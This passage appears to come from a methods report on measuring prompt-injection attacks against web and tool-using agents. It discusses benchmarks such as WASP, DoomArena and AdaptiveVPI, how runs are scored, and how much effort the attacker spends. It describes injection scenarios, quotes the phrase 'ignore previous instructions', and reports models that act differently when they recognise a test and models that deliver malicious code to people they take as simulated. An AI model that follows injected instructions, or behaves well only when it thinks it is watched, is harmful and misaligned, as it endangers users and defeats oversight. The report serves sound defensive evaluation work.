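Khodayari and colleagues also had to search for phrases they already knew. They report that 99% of their injections try to override the model's task directly, which is unsurprising because their search list includes phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Only 11% of the attacks in BrowseSafe++ have the corresponding label. The two studies define their categories differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search method shaped both collections.

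The obvious check is to read a random sample of pages that no filter flagged. This would take a lot of reading, because only about one page in 124,000 in the Common Crawl sample had a confirmed injection, and even 100,000 random pages might contain none. An easier check compares the two routes into BrowseSafe++, keyword rules and a classifier. If the keyword rules found 1,000 confirmed injections and the classifier independently flagged 800 of them, the classifier would catch about 80% of injections that contain such keywords. It may catch far fewer of the others, so 80% is better treated as an optimistic estimate of its overall catch rate.

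Even a perfect sample of real injections would represent only the attacks that agents meet now. When Chen and colleagues replayed their injections unchanged, the attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, but they succeeded on far more after they were revised against the agent.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an agent that inferred it was in a sandboxed evaluation from how it had been set up and what it knew about the institute's work. A cloned shop at a local address offers many similar clues.

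*WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on browser agents. They ran six frontier models on DoomArena, on WASP, and on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that call software tools, for a total of 4,608 runs. When asked what the runs were for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned without being asked that they might be in an evaluation.

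Li and colleagues then added to DoomArena an explicit cue that the run was an evaluation. The attack success rate fell by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length that didn't mention evaluation had no such effect, so the drop came from the cue's content, not its length.

DoomArena may be an unusual case. In the original study, Boisvert and colleagues hid their banner attacks in accessibility labels, where a person wouldn't see them. A label full of commands is already odd, so the cue might have a larger or smaller effect when the attack is in an ordinary forum comment.

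The 10.9 points also don't directly measure how far a benchmark misjudges real use, because some models had already recognised the test without the cue. A simple model helps here. Let s be the share of ordinary benchmark runs that a model treats as tests. Let aₜ be the attack success rate in those runs and aᵣ the rate in runs that it treats as real. If the cue convinces the model every time, then:

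rate without the cue = s·aₜ + (1 − s)·aᵣ

rate with the cue = aₜ

drop = (1 − s)(aᵣ − aₜ)

The benchmark then understates the real rate by s(aᵣ − aₜ), which equals the drop multiplied by s/(1 − s). With a drop of 10.9 points, the gap is 2.7 points if the model treats a fifth of the runs as tests and 10.9 points if it treats half as tests. This assumes that runs differ only in whether the model takes them for tests, which is surely too simple, but a tester needs to know s as well as the drop because the same drop can imply very different gaps.

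The value of s is hard to measure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions of testing as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model whether it thought it was being tested probably gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question draws its attention to something that may not have affected its behaviour during the task.

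Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 tasks on WebArena-Verified and rewrote them to look more realistic. Attacks succeeded in 80.7% of runs, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP, and models showed less awareness than on a version without the rewriting. But their method also adapts the attacks and makes them harder to resist, so we can't credit the whole increase to realism.

### Evidence from agents that don't use browsers

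Other recent evidence comes from different kinds of agent, and much of it concerns a model's own misconduct rather than injections. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the hazards that are easiest to recognise may also look most like a test.

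*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its conduct is being tested, from simulation awareness, its recognition that its surroundings are fake. Evaluation awareness may make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low because the model behaves better than usual, while simulation awareness may make it too high because the model thinks its victims are fictional and does things it would otherwise avoid. An unconvincing online shop could have either effect on an agent that reads an injection there.

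Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each model attacked people who had nothing to do with the challenge. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to these people in 60% of runs, and in only 2% did it mention in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate is hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but also recognised the test much more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

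Discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would be a mistake. The investigation began because Mythos 5 had attacked real people during an earlier test while describing them as simulated. The post *models may behave worse when eval aware* also reports that models sometimes take harmful actions while clearly reasoning that the scenario is fictional.

Keeping only the runs with no mention of testing doesn't solve the problem either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such mentions changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on open-weight models' answers. In a third, what models had learned about evaluations in training made them safer even when they never mentioned being tested.

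### Checking the situation

A tester can start by counting how often the agent mentions testing unprompted in its reasoning and answers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a language model scanned the transcripts and people reviewed the ones it flagged. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, according to the case study, because many dangerous situations look like tests when they don't yet arise in ordinary use. Suspicion is easier to avoid in browser benchmarks, since upvoting a forum reply is a normal request.

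Ahlqvist and colleagues measure realism by showing a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the test 50% of the time. Their simulated audits, in which one model invents a situation for another, were picked 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This rose to 26% after they used feedback from the tested model to refine each step of the simulation.

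They also ran coding audits inside scaffolds developers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% with Claude Opus 4.8. The same comparison would work for browser agents if a company supplied records of real sessions with the users' permission. The paired sessions should be about equally long, or the model may simply pick the shorter one.

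The cue experiment in WARP complements these measures by testing whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Each case needs three versions: one with the cue, one with neutral text of the same length and one with neither. If the cue makes no difference, either this awareness doesn't change the model's behaviour or the model had already recognised the test. The transcript comparison helps distinguish these explanations.

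### The same threat under another name

A score can also depend on how a benchmark presents an attack, even if the model never recognises a test. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, measured this in 28,904 runs on three benchmarks for agents that call software tools. They changed only what the agent could read and kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the environment and the scoring rule fixed. If T is the change, B the benchmark and m the model, the sensitivity is the difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

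Δ = ASR(T(B), m) − ASR(B, m)

Karamchandani and colleagues changed the names of tools in three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) offers the agent hostile tools with names such as DNSPoisoning, which the researchers changed to DNSConfiguration. MCPTox hides its attacks in the descriptions of tools with neutral names, so they gave those tools threatening names. AgentDojo has no hostile tools, and its injections try to make the agent misuse an ordinary tool. The researchers gave that tool a threatening name and description.

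| Benchmark and change | Model | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, neutral names for hostile tools | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 |
| ASB, neutral names for hostile tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 |
| MCPTox, threatening names for neutral tools | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% | −11.00 |
| MCPTox, threatening names for neutral tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% | −4.11 |
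| AgentDojo, threatening wording for an ordinary tool | GPT-4o-mini | 22.74% | 22.24% | −0.50 |

In the ASB rows, an attack counts as successful only if the agent used the hostile tool and never refused. The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases run from about 4 to 19 points and from 6 to 21 points. The interval for AgentDojo runs from −3.7 to +2.5 points, so the effect isn't always large. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for us to tell why AgentDojo's score barely moved.

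Threatening words explain only part of the result. On MCPTox, harmless names with the same length and capitalisation as the threatening ones lowered GPT-5-mini's rate by 8.54 points, most of the 11.00-point drop. Two sets of character-for-character identical cases also differed by about two points, which gives a rough idea of how much comes from chance. A tool called DNSConfiguration may also seem to do a different job from one called DNSPoisoning. Karamchandani and colleagues planned a stricter control for ASB but abandoned it because only 10 of the new names passed a blind check that they still described the same function.

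How to interpret such a difference depends on who chooses the wording. An attacker who supplies a tool can easily give it a harmless name, so ASB's original scores understate what that attacker could achieve. If only the benchmark's designer controls the wording, the difference shows how much the score depends on a design decision.

### A matching test for web pages

Karamchandani and colleagues didn't test web pages or screenshots, so their numbers don't apply to browser agents. A similar experiment would be easy to set up on the cycling forum. The tester would keep the user's task (upvoting the reply about the floor pump) and the exact wording of user4471's comment the same, and change one other thing at a time.

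| Change | Visible in the tree | Visible in the screenshot | Who controls it in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and typeface | No | Yes | The site |
| Hidden labels on buttons | Yes | No | The site |
| The forum's name | Yes | Yes | The site |
| The other replies | Yes | Yes | Other users |
| The hostile account's name and portrait | Name only, unless the portrait has a description | Yes | The attacker |

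The username "user4471" looks like a throwaway account, and an attacker could just as easily choose a name like "tandem_ana". For changes the attacker controls, the tester should report the highest success rate alongside the original. For other changes, the range of success rates across versions is more useful.

The tester should finalize all the versions before running any agent, and check in the saved observations that the comment still reaches the model in each one. A larger typeface, for instance, could push it off the screen. Each version also needs its own clean runs. Running the original page twice shows how much the score varies by chance.

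Small experiments will miss all but the largest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, a tester needs about 350 independent runs per version. WASP has 84 cases, so each case would have to run more than four times per version, and repeating a case adds less information than adding a new one.

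## Scoring a run

To interpret an attack rate, a reader needs to know what the benchmark counted and what it divided by. When OpenAI's o1 model went through WASP's 84 cases once, the attack rate was 85.7% counting runs in which the agent started to follow the injection, and 16.7% counting runs in which the attacker got what they wanted.

### Ways a run can end

On the cycling forum, the user wants an upvote for the reply about the floor pump, and the attacker wants their own email address in the user's account. An agent might do any of the following:

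| What the agent does | Met the injection | Diverted | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up before opening the thread | No | No | No |
| Reads the hostile comment and ignores it | Yes | No | No |
| Reads it and warns the user | Yes | No | No |
| Opens the account settings, then returns to the thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opens the settings but can't find the email field | Yes | Yes | No |
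| Saves the attacker's address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The upvote needs a separate record because it can accompany almost any of these outcomes, including the last.

An agent that saves the address and later changes it back is harder to classify. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses three programs to check each run on its nine test websites. One checks the user's goal, another the attacker's goal, and the third whether an earlier harmful change is gone by the end. If it is, the attack counts as a failure. That is reasonable for a setting that nobody used in the meantime, but a few minutes with the wrong email address may be enough for an attacker to reset the password, and an agent can't take back a message it has sent. For goals like these, a tester should record whether the harm ever happened.

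Failed attacks are also worth breaking down by outcome. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of one agent system, and 68.4% of them ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the injected content reached the model but had no effect that met the criteria for full or partial success. Both groups count as failed attacks, but only the refusals are direct evidence that the agent rejected something.

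### Four rates and their denominators

Let N be the number of runs with an injection planted in the environment. Of these, D are runs in which the agent was diverted, A are runs in which the attacker's goal was met, and U are runs in which the agent completed the user's task. Then:

diversion rate = D / N

attack success rate = A / N

utility under attack = U / N

success given diversion = (runs in both A and D) / D

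The first three rates use every attacked run. The fourth uses only the diverted runs, so it can rise even as diversions become rarer. This would happen if a defence stopped all the clumsy diversions but none of the competent ones.

Utility under attack is hard to interpret without results for the same tasks with no attack. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested completed 61.9% of user tasks without an attack and 44.4% under their adaptive attacks, so most of the failures under attack would have happened anyway. Utility also depends on the choice of task. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) that most benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's request. On such tasks, a defence that stops the agent from using anything it reads can score well on utility, but it would fail if a user asked the agent to follow a configuration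 file. WASP's thumbs-up task has this weakness, since the agent needs the button but not the text of the issue.

### Runs that never met the injection

Let E be the number of runs in which the injection reached the model. If every successful attack went through exposure and diversion, the attack success rate splits into three factors:

A / N = (E / N) × (D / E) × (A / D)

The first factor depends on the page, the scaffold and how the agent navigates. The second depends on whether the model follows the injection, and the third depends largely on whether the model can finish what the attacker asks.

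Separating out the unexposed runs can reverse a ranking. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 runs in which the attack arrived in data from a service or in a local file.

| | Service data | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Attack success rate, all runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Injection found in the log | 96.7% | 69.3% |
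| Attack success rate, injection found | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Service data looks slightly more dangerous than local files across all runs, but local files are more dangerous by seven points among the runs where the log contains the injection.

The exposure figures have errors too. For service data, the search also accepted fragments of the harmless text around the injection, which probably inflated the 96.7%. It also seems to have missed some injections. Of the 755 local-file runs where the search found no match, 267 were successful attacks, a count obtained by subtracting the successes with a match from all successes. In these runs, either the injection was present in a form the search didn't recognise, or the agent took the unsafe action for some other reason. A failed search therefore doesn't establish that the injection was absent, which is another reason to save the model's exact input.

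*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares single web agents with teams of agents and labels exposure for every run. It calls a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning. It treats a low attack rate as evidence of robustness only when exposure is high. Testers can follow this rule and still publish the attack rate over all runs.

### WASP's two scorers

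WASP measures diversion and completion differently. For diversion, Evtimov and colleagues gave GPT-4o the agent's reasoning and actions and asked it to choose between "compromised", "not compromised" and "outright refusal". The judge's instructions include worked examples. An agent doesn't count as compromised if it is merely confused or strays to the site's homepage.

Each attacker goal has its own rule for completion, which checks the final state, for instance whether the user's data has reached the attacker's server. Similar rules check the user's task, such as whether an issue has gained a thumbs-up.

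The table shows the published rates converted back into counts out of 84. The last column is based on the assumption that the judge marked every successful run as diverted.

| Agent | Diverted | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Success given diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, instructions in the system message | 72 (85.7%) | 14 (16.7%) | 59 (70.2%) | 19% |
| o1, instructions in the developer message | 49 (58.3%) | 13 (15.5%) | 56 (66.7%) | 27% |
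| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 49 (58.3%) | 5 (6.0%) | 47 (56.0%) | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 (53.6%) | 3 (3.6%) | 51 (60.7%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page text as tool output | 45 (53.6%) | 0 | 25 (29.8%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard scaffold | 29 (34.5%) | 2 (2.4%) | 63 (75.0%) | 7% |

The two o1 rows differ only in where the scaffold put the instructions about the agent's tools. Moving them to the developer message prevented 23 diversions but only one completed attack, so the diversion rate alone would overstate how much the change improved security.

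GPT-4o-mini with page text as tool output has the best attack success rate, zero, but the worst utility, finishing the user's task in fewer than a third of its runs. The zero has little to do with resisting injections, since the agent was diverted in more than half of its runs. Zero successes in 84 runs also doesn't rule out a small positive rate.

These figures come from the preprint, last revised in May 2025. The abstract of the final NeurIPS version by Evtimov and colleagues gives the same headline figure, with attacks partially succeeding in up to 86% of cases. The preprint's completion rate of 29.4% for the second o1 set-up on the 42 plain-text injections is probably a misprint, because no whole number of runs out of 42 gives that rate. Nine runs would give 21.4%, which fits the total of 13.

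### Security through incompetence

Of o1's 72 diverted runs, 14 ended with the attacker's goal met, or 19%. If a more capable agent were diverted equally often but finished 80% of what it started, the attack would succeed in about 58 runs:

72 × 0.80 / 84 ≈ 69%

The attack success rate would rise from 17% to 69% without the agent becoming more susceptible to injections. Evtimov and colleagues call o1's protection "security through incompetence". As part of their evidence, they tested agents on ordinary WebArena tasks for the same two sites, without injections. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree completed 19%, o1 21% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 only 2%.

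Skill at ordinary tasks only loosely predicts skill at an attacker's tasks. GPT-4o was nearly as good as o1 at ordinary tasks but completed the attack in only one of its 27 diverted runs with the accessibility tree. Part of the reason may be that the scaffold gave GPT-4o no memory of earlier pages, so it could lose the attacker's instructions.

Later results for GPT-4o support this reading. Huang and colleagues also used the VisualWebArena scaffold, but their attacker can place a second injection on the page that the first one leads to. Under pop-up attacks, GPT-4o clicked the bait in 83.3% of runs and the attack succeeded in 42.3%. If every success began with that click, GPT-4o finished about half of the attacks it engaged with, compared with 3 of 36 in WASP with set-of-marks. Huang's attacker also adapted its attacks and had different goals on different sites, so the second injection can't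 be credited with the whole difference. Still, "incompetence" clearly describes how an agent performs on a particular attack, not a fixed property of the model.

WASP's agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and their capable successors can finish long tasks. Resistance to injected content has also changed, so the 69% illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. When Huang and colleagues put hostile content on web pages in October 2026, GPT-4o clicked the injected button or link in 74.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%.

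The overall attack success rates for the two newer models, 9.7% and 15.2%, are higher than these click rates because they cover more kinds of attack. The click rate covers only attacks through web pages, while the overall rate also includes attacks that add text to the user's own request. Those attacks need no click on the page and succeeded about a third of the time. Dividing the overall rate by the click rate would therefore give a meaningless "success given diversion" of well over 100%.

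### Three levels in AdaptiveVPI

A newer benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, splits an attack into three stages and avoids asking a judge what the agent intended. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put an ordinary-looking pop-up on a copy of a real website, such as a notice that the session has expired. Its button leads somewhere harmful. They then score each run from page addresses, the agent's actions and the test site's request logs:

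- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: the agent tries to interact with that page, for example by clicking or typing. Scrolling, waiting and going back don't count.
- Compromise: the agent completes the harmful act, which is typing into a fake login form, granting a permission or requesting a malicious file.

"Diversion" has a narrower meaning here than in WASP, where an agent can count as diverted before it reaches any destination. TRAP's attack success rate counts a click that lands on the attacker's site and corresponds to AdaptiveVPI's first level.

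For logins and permissions, each level contains the next, so the rates fall from one level to the next. Direct downloads don't fit this pattern because the first click on the pop-up requests the file, and there is no attacker's page to reach or interact with. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave downloads out of the first two rates but include them in the third. With 180 runs for each kind of harm, the first two rates are out of 360 runs and the third is out of 540.

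The effect appears in their undefended browser agent, which read a screenshot and a list of page elements. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Level | Logins and permissions (360 runs) | Direct downloads (180 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 360 (100%) | Not applicable |
| Engagement | 305 (84.7%) | Not applicable |
| Compromise | 302 (83.9%) | 180 (100%) |

The published compromise rate is 89.3% (482 of 540), higher than the engagement rate of 84.7%. Within the first column, the compromise rate is lower than the engagement rate, and nearly every agent that interacted with the attacker's page went on to carry out the harmful action.

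The mismatch becomes extreme with a detector called SnapGuard, where a screenshot agent had 76.7% diversion, 0.0% engagement and 24.3% compromise. In almost a quarter of the login and permission runs, the agent never reached the hostile page. In the rest, the detector raised an alarm after the page had loaded but before the agent could act on it. All of the roughly 131 compromises were downloads, so the attack succeeded in about 73% of download runs and in none of the others. A table with one row per kind of harm would have shown this clearly.

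A program can easily check these definitions, but they are crude in places. A click on empty space counts as engagement. Typing any text into the login page counts as compromise, even if the agent makes up a username and never submits it. This is defensible because a hostile page can record keystrokes, but it is a weaker standard than requiring the theft of a real password.

### Five ways to decide what happened

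| Scorer | Typical false success | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The harmful state existed before the run, or the rule is too loose | The agent reached the goal by a route the rule doesn't cover |
| Request log | The browser contacted the address without the agent's doing | The harm sent nothing to the attacker |
| Planted marker string | The agent quoted the string in a warning | The agent reworded, shortened or encoded it |
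| LLM judge | The agent announced an act that never took effect | The judge overlooked one step in a long log |
| Human review | The reviewer read intent into a stray click | The log lacked the decisive screenshot |

State checks suit goals such as changing an email address or deleting a project. Huang and colleagues require the check for the attacker's goal to be false before each run, which removes one source of false successes. Badly written rules are harder to catch. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a capability benchmark, and found 27 that accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. Of 158 faults that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One program gave full marks even when every transaction had gone to "unknown customer", because it compared only totals. In a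 security benchmark, a rule that counts project members without checking their names would have the same fault.

Request logs are well suited to scoring data theft. *Silent Egress* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the agent contacts the attacker's address, which never happened in 120 control runs on harmless pages. That control is fairly easy to pass, because an agent that has never seen the address is unlikely to guess it. A harder control would show the address on the page without asking the agent to visit it. The log also needs to include the content of each request, since contacting the attacker's server without sending any data isn't theft.

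A planted marker is a unique invented string, such as a fake order number, that the tester puts in the user's private data. If it turns up in a public comment or a request to the attacker, private data has leaked. The tester must search for the marker only in places the attacker can read, or an agent that warns its user about a request for order number 48-XQ will count as a leak. A useful rule from *CARI* (2026), a study of coding agents, is to count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful operation, not if it just describes the operation or prints the command for it.

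Work on chat models suggests that simple text matching can be a poor measure of attack success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 responses and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labelers found 48 successes. Word matching missed seven of those and added 27 that the humans had rejected. The cutoff also mattered, since one judge's scores gave a rate of 4.6% when grades of 3 and above on a five-point scale counted as successes, but 1.3% when only the top grade did.

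### Judges and human reviewers

LLM judges are useful for detecting diversion, which often leaves no trace in the final state. RedTeamCUA also uses an LLM judge to measure its attempt rate. On 100 hand-labelled logs from VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges was right about attempts in 98% and about completions in 95%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone was right in 91% and 93%, respectively. *SynChain* (2026) reports 96% agreement between its judge and humans on 100 computer-use logs. All four errors were false successes, but four are too few to establish a bias.

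Judges agree less about partial compliance than about full success. In the DeepSeek Harness study, the two judges found similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). A diversion rate depends on borderline cases like these, so a difference of a few points between two benchmarks with different judges may come entirely from the judges.

A judge is a poor choice for scoring completion when a program can check the state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell finished runs from runs that only looked finished, on two benchmarks for agents that call software tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the first benchmark, even with the full task specification. On the second, GPT-4o scored 0.537 after the researchers told it that read-only requests cannot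 complete a task that requires writing data. An injected agent that says "I have updated the email address" after a failed save would test the same weakness in a judge.

Human review is slow but can catch things no rule covers. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a reviewer went through all 1,200 logs by hand and also recorded whether the agent's final answer told the user about the injection, which would at least let the user start repairing the damage.

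Human raters also disagree. In *ASPI* (2026), their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was about 0.80 for attack success and 0.505 for the usefulness of the agent's work. Utility under attack may therefore be less reliable than attack success when the user's task is less clear-cut than giving a thumbs-up.

### An audit of 150 failures

The best evidence on scoring errors for agents that use screens comes from capability benchmarks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agent had really failed in 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models labelled every run. Two groups of people then separately reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

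| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five recommended books but still failed. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, CAPTCHAs and broken search engines stopped the agents.

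The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. The share of verdicts that each reviewing model or group called wrong also varied, from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 shared runs. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

*VeriCUA* (2026) also found errors in OSWorld's official scoring program. Its verification agent passed 28 runs that the program had failed, and the program was wrong in about 18 of them.

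### What similar errors would do to an attack rate

Dong and colleagues did not audit any security benchmark, and they checked only recorded failures, so their results do not measure false successes. Still, a program that checks whether an agent has changed a setting works the same way whether the user or an attacker wanted the change, and it can go wrong in the same ways. In WASP, for example, one attack goal is to make the attacker a project owner. If the agent gave the attacker a slightly lower role, a strict check would record the attack as a failure, although the attacker would have gained access.

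When a checker wrongly rejects a result, the agent looks less capable in a capability test and safer in a security test. However, applying the audit's 15.3% to every failed attack would exaggerate the problem. In a capability benchmark the agent tries to do the task in nearly every run, but in many failed attacks it never tried to do what the attacker wanted, so there was no success for the checker to miss.

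A fairer illustration applies the 10.7% of wrongly rejected results only to diverted runs that WASP scored as failures.

| Agent | Diverted, scored as failures | Overlooked successes at 10.7% | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, first set-up | 58 | about 6 | 16.7% → 24% |
| GPT-4o with the tree | 26 | about 3 | 1.2% → 4.5% |

The lower rate more than triples, while the higher one grows by less than half. Broken tasks affect the rates less. If 4.7% of o1's 70 failed attacks had been impossible to complete, removing them from the denominator would only raise its rate from 16.7% to 17.3%.

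False successes distort low attack success rates the most. If a scorer wrongly credits the attacker in 2% of unsuccessful runs, a true rate of 1% appears as about 3%, while a true rate of 50% appears as 51%. The scorer's overall accuracy is not enough to correct for this, so the tester needs its false-positive and false-negative rates separately, measured on runs from the same benchmark.

When successes are rare, a tester can read all of them by hand. The next runs to read are those in which the attack diverted the agent but apparently failed, because overlooked successes are most likely to be there. For o1 in WASP, the tester would read the 14 successes, the 58 diverted failures, and a few of the remaining 12 runs in case the judge missed a diversion.

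## Deciding how hard the attacker tries

Even with perfect scoring, an attack rate applies only to attackers who try about as hard as the benchmark's did. An injection that fails once may work on the fifth visit, or after the attacker sees the agent's response and changes a sentence. WASP and TRAP use injections that were written in advance and never revised, so their rates apply to an attacker who posts an injection and leaves it unchanged.

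### Five levels of effort

| Level | What the attacker does | Queries and attempts to report | Access to report | Money and time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Writes the injection before the test and uses it once per case | One run per case, plus any trial runs during the writing | What the writer knew about the task and the agent | Hours of writing |
| Several fixed attempts | Repeats the same text or works through a prepared list | Attempts per case, and whether the wording varies | The same | Cost of the extra runs |
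| Revision after feedback | Changes the injection after each failure | Maximum attempts, average number used, and calls to helper models | What the attacker sees after a failure: the outcome, the agent's answer or its full log | Model fees and hours per case |
| Trained attacker | Trains a model to write injections, or computes a picture | Queries to the target during training, and attempts during the test | The target's weights, its output probabilities or only its answers | Computing time for training and for each case |
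| Human red team | Recruits people to invent attacks | Submissions per person and per target | What the people see and what they know about the defences | Number of people, hours, pay and prizes |

The levels are only roughly in order of strength. A trained model may do worse than a skilled person working for an afternoon, or than a fixed text that its author has refined for weeks.

That polishing is easy to leave out of the budget. Suppose a researcher tries fifty wordings on GPT-4o and publishes the best one as a fixed attack. The benchmark then runs it once per case, and counting only those runs leaves out the fifty earlier attempts. Other models may look safer partly because nobody tuned the wording to them.

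Counting attempts at test time also understates the effort behind a trained attacker. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues describe AdvAgent, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write instructions for chosen fields in a page's HTML. Because of this earlier training, it needs few attempts at test time. *MUZZLE* also points out that AdvAgent's developers tested it on frozen copies of pages, so its results don't show whether an agent on a working site would carry out the attacker's goal.

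### A one per cent chance, many times over

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An agent that resists 99% of attacks is therefore poorly protected against someone who can keep trying for free.

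Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It gives too high a result when some cases are much harder than others. Imagine that a fifth of cases fall to 5% of attempts and the rest never fall. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in

0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 20%

of cases instead of 63%. Extra attempts achieve nothing in the cases that can't fall. Repeating exactly the same text may also add little, because a model with little randomness in its output tends to respond in the same way. In real use, a moderator might delete the comment or close the attacker's account after the first few attempts.

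The formula gives too low a result when the attacker learns from failures, because p then rises from one attempt to the next.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used software tools in AgentDojo, so it had no browser or screen. The five attacker goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

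If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, six independent attempts would be enough to succeed in more than 99% of cases. The measured rate was only 80%, so in some cases the attack almost never succeeded. CAISI found that success rates varied widely across the five goals. Large-scale data theft was among the goals with low rates, but it does far more damage than a harmless email, so the average over all five is a poor guide to risk.

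### Per attempt or per scenario

A tester who makes several attempts at each scenario can report two different success rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. RedTeamCUA made three attempts per scenario and reported 32.3% per attempt and 42.9% per scenario for the same Claude agent. The gap usually grows with more attempts.

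The two rates suit different attackers. Suppose the agents of 1,000 users read user4471's comment on the cycling forum, and each has a 1% chance of following its instructions to the end. The attacker can expect ten stolen accounts (1,000 × 0.01), even if the attempts aren't independent. This attacker doesn't care whose accounts they are, so success per attempt is the right rate. An attacker who wants one particular person's account and can keep emailing that person needs only one success, so the rate per scenario is more relevant.

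Repeated attempts also magnify scoring errors. If a scorer wrongly credits the attacker in 1% of failed runs, and these errors are independent, 64 failed attempts will produce at least one false success in 47% of scenarios. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is still 6%. A search that revises its attacks may produce more false successes, because it can drift towards wordings that trigger scoring errors. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore have people check the winning runs, or repeat each winning injection a few times from a fresh start.

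### BrowseSafe-Adapt

The largest of these experiments on revision starts mostly from real attacks. Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ and built a search procedure, BrowseSafe-Adapt, around them. They ran it against agents based on seven models, with up to 64 attempts for each task and agent.

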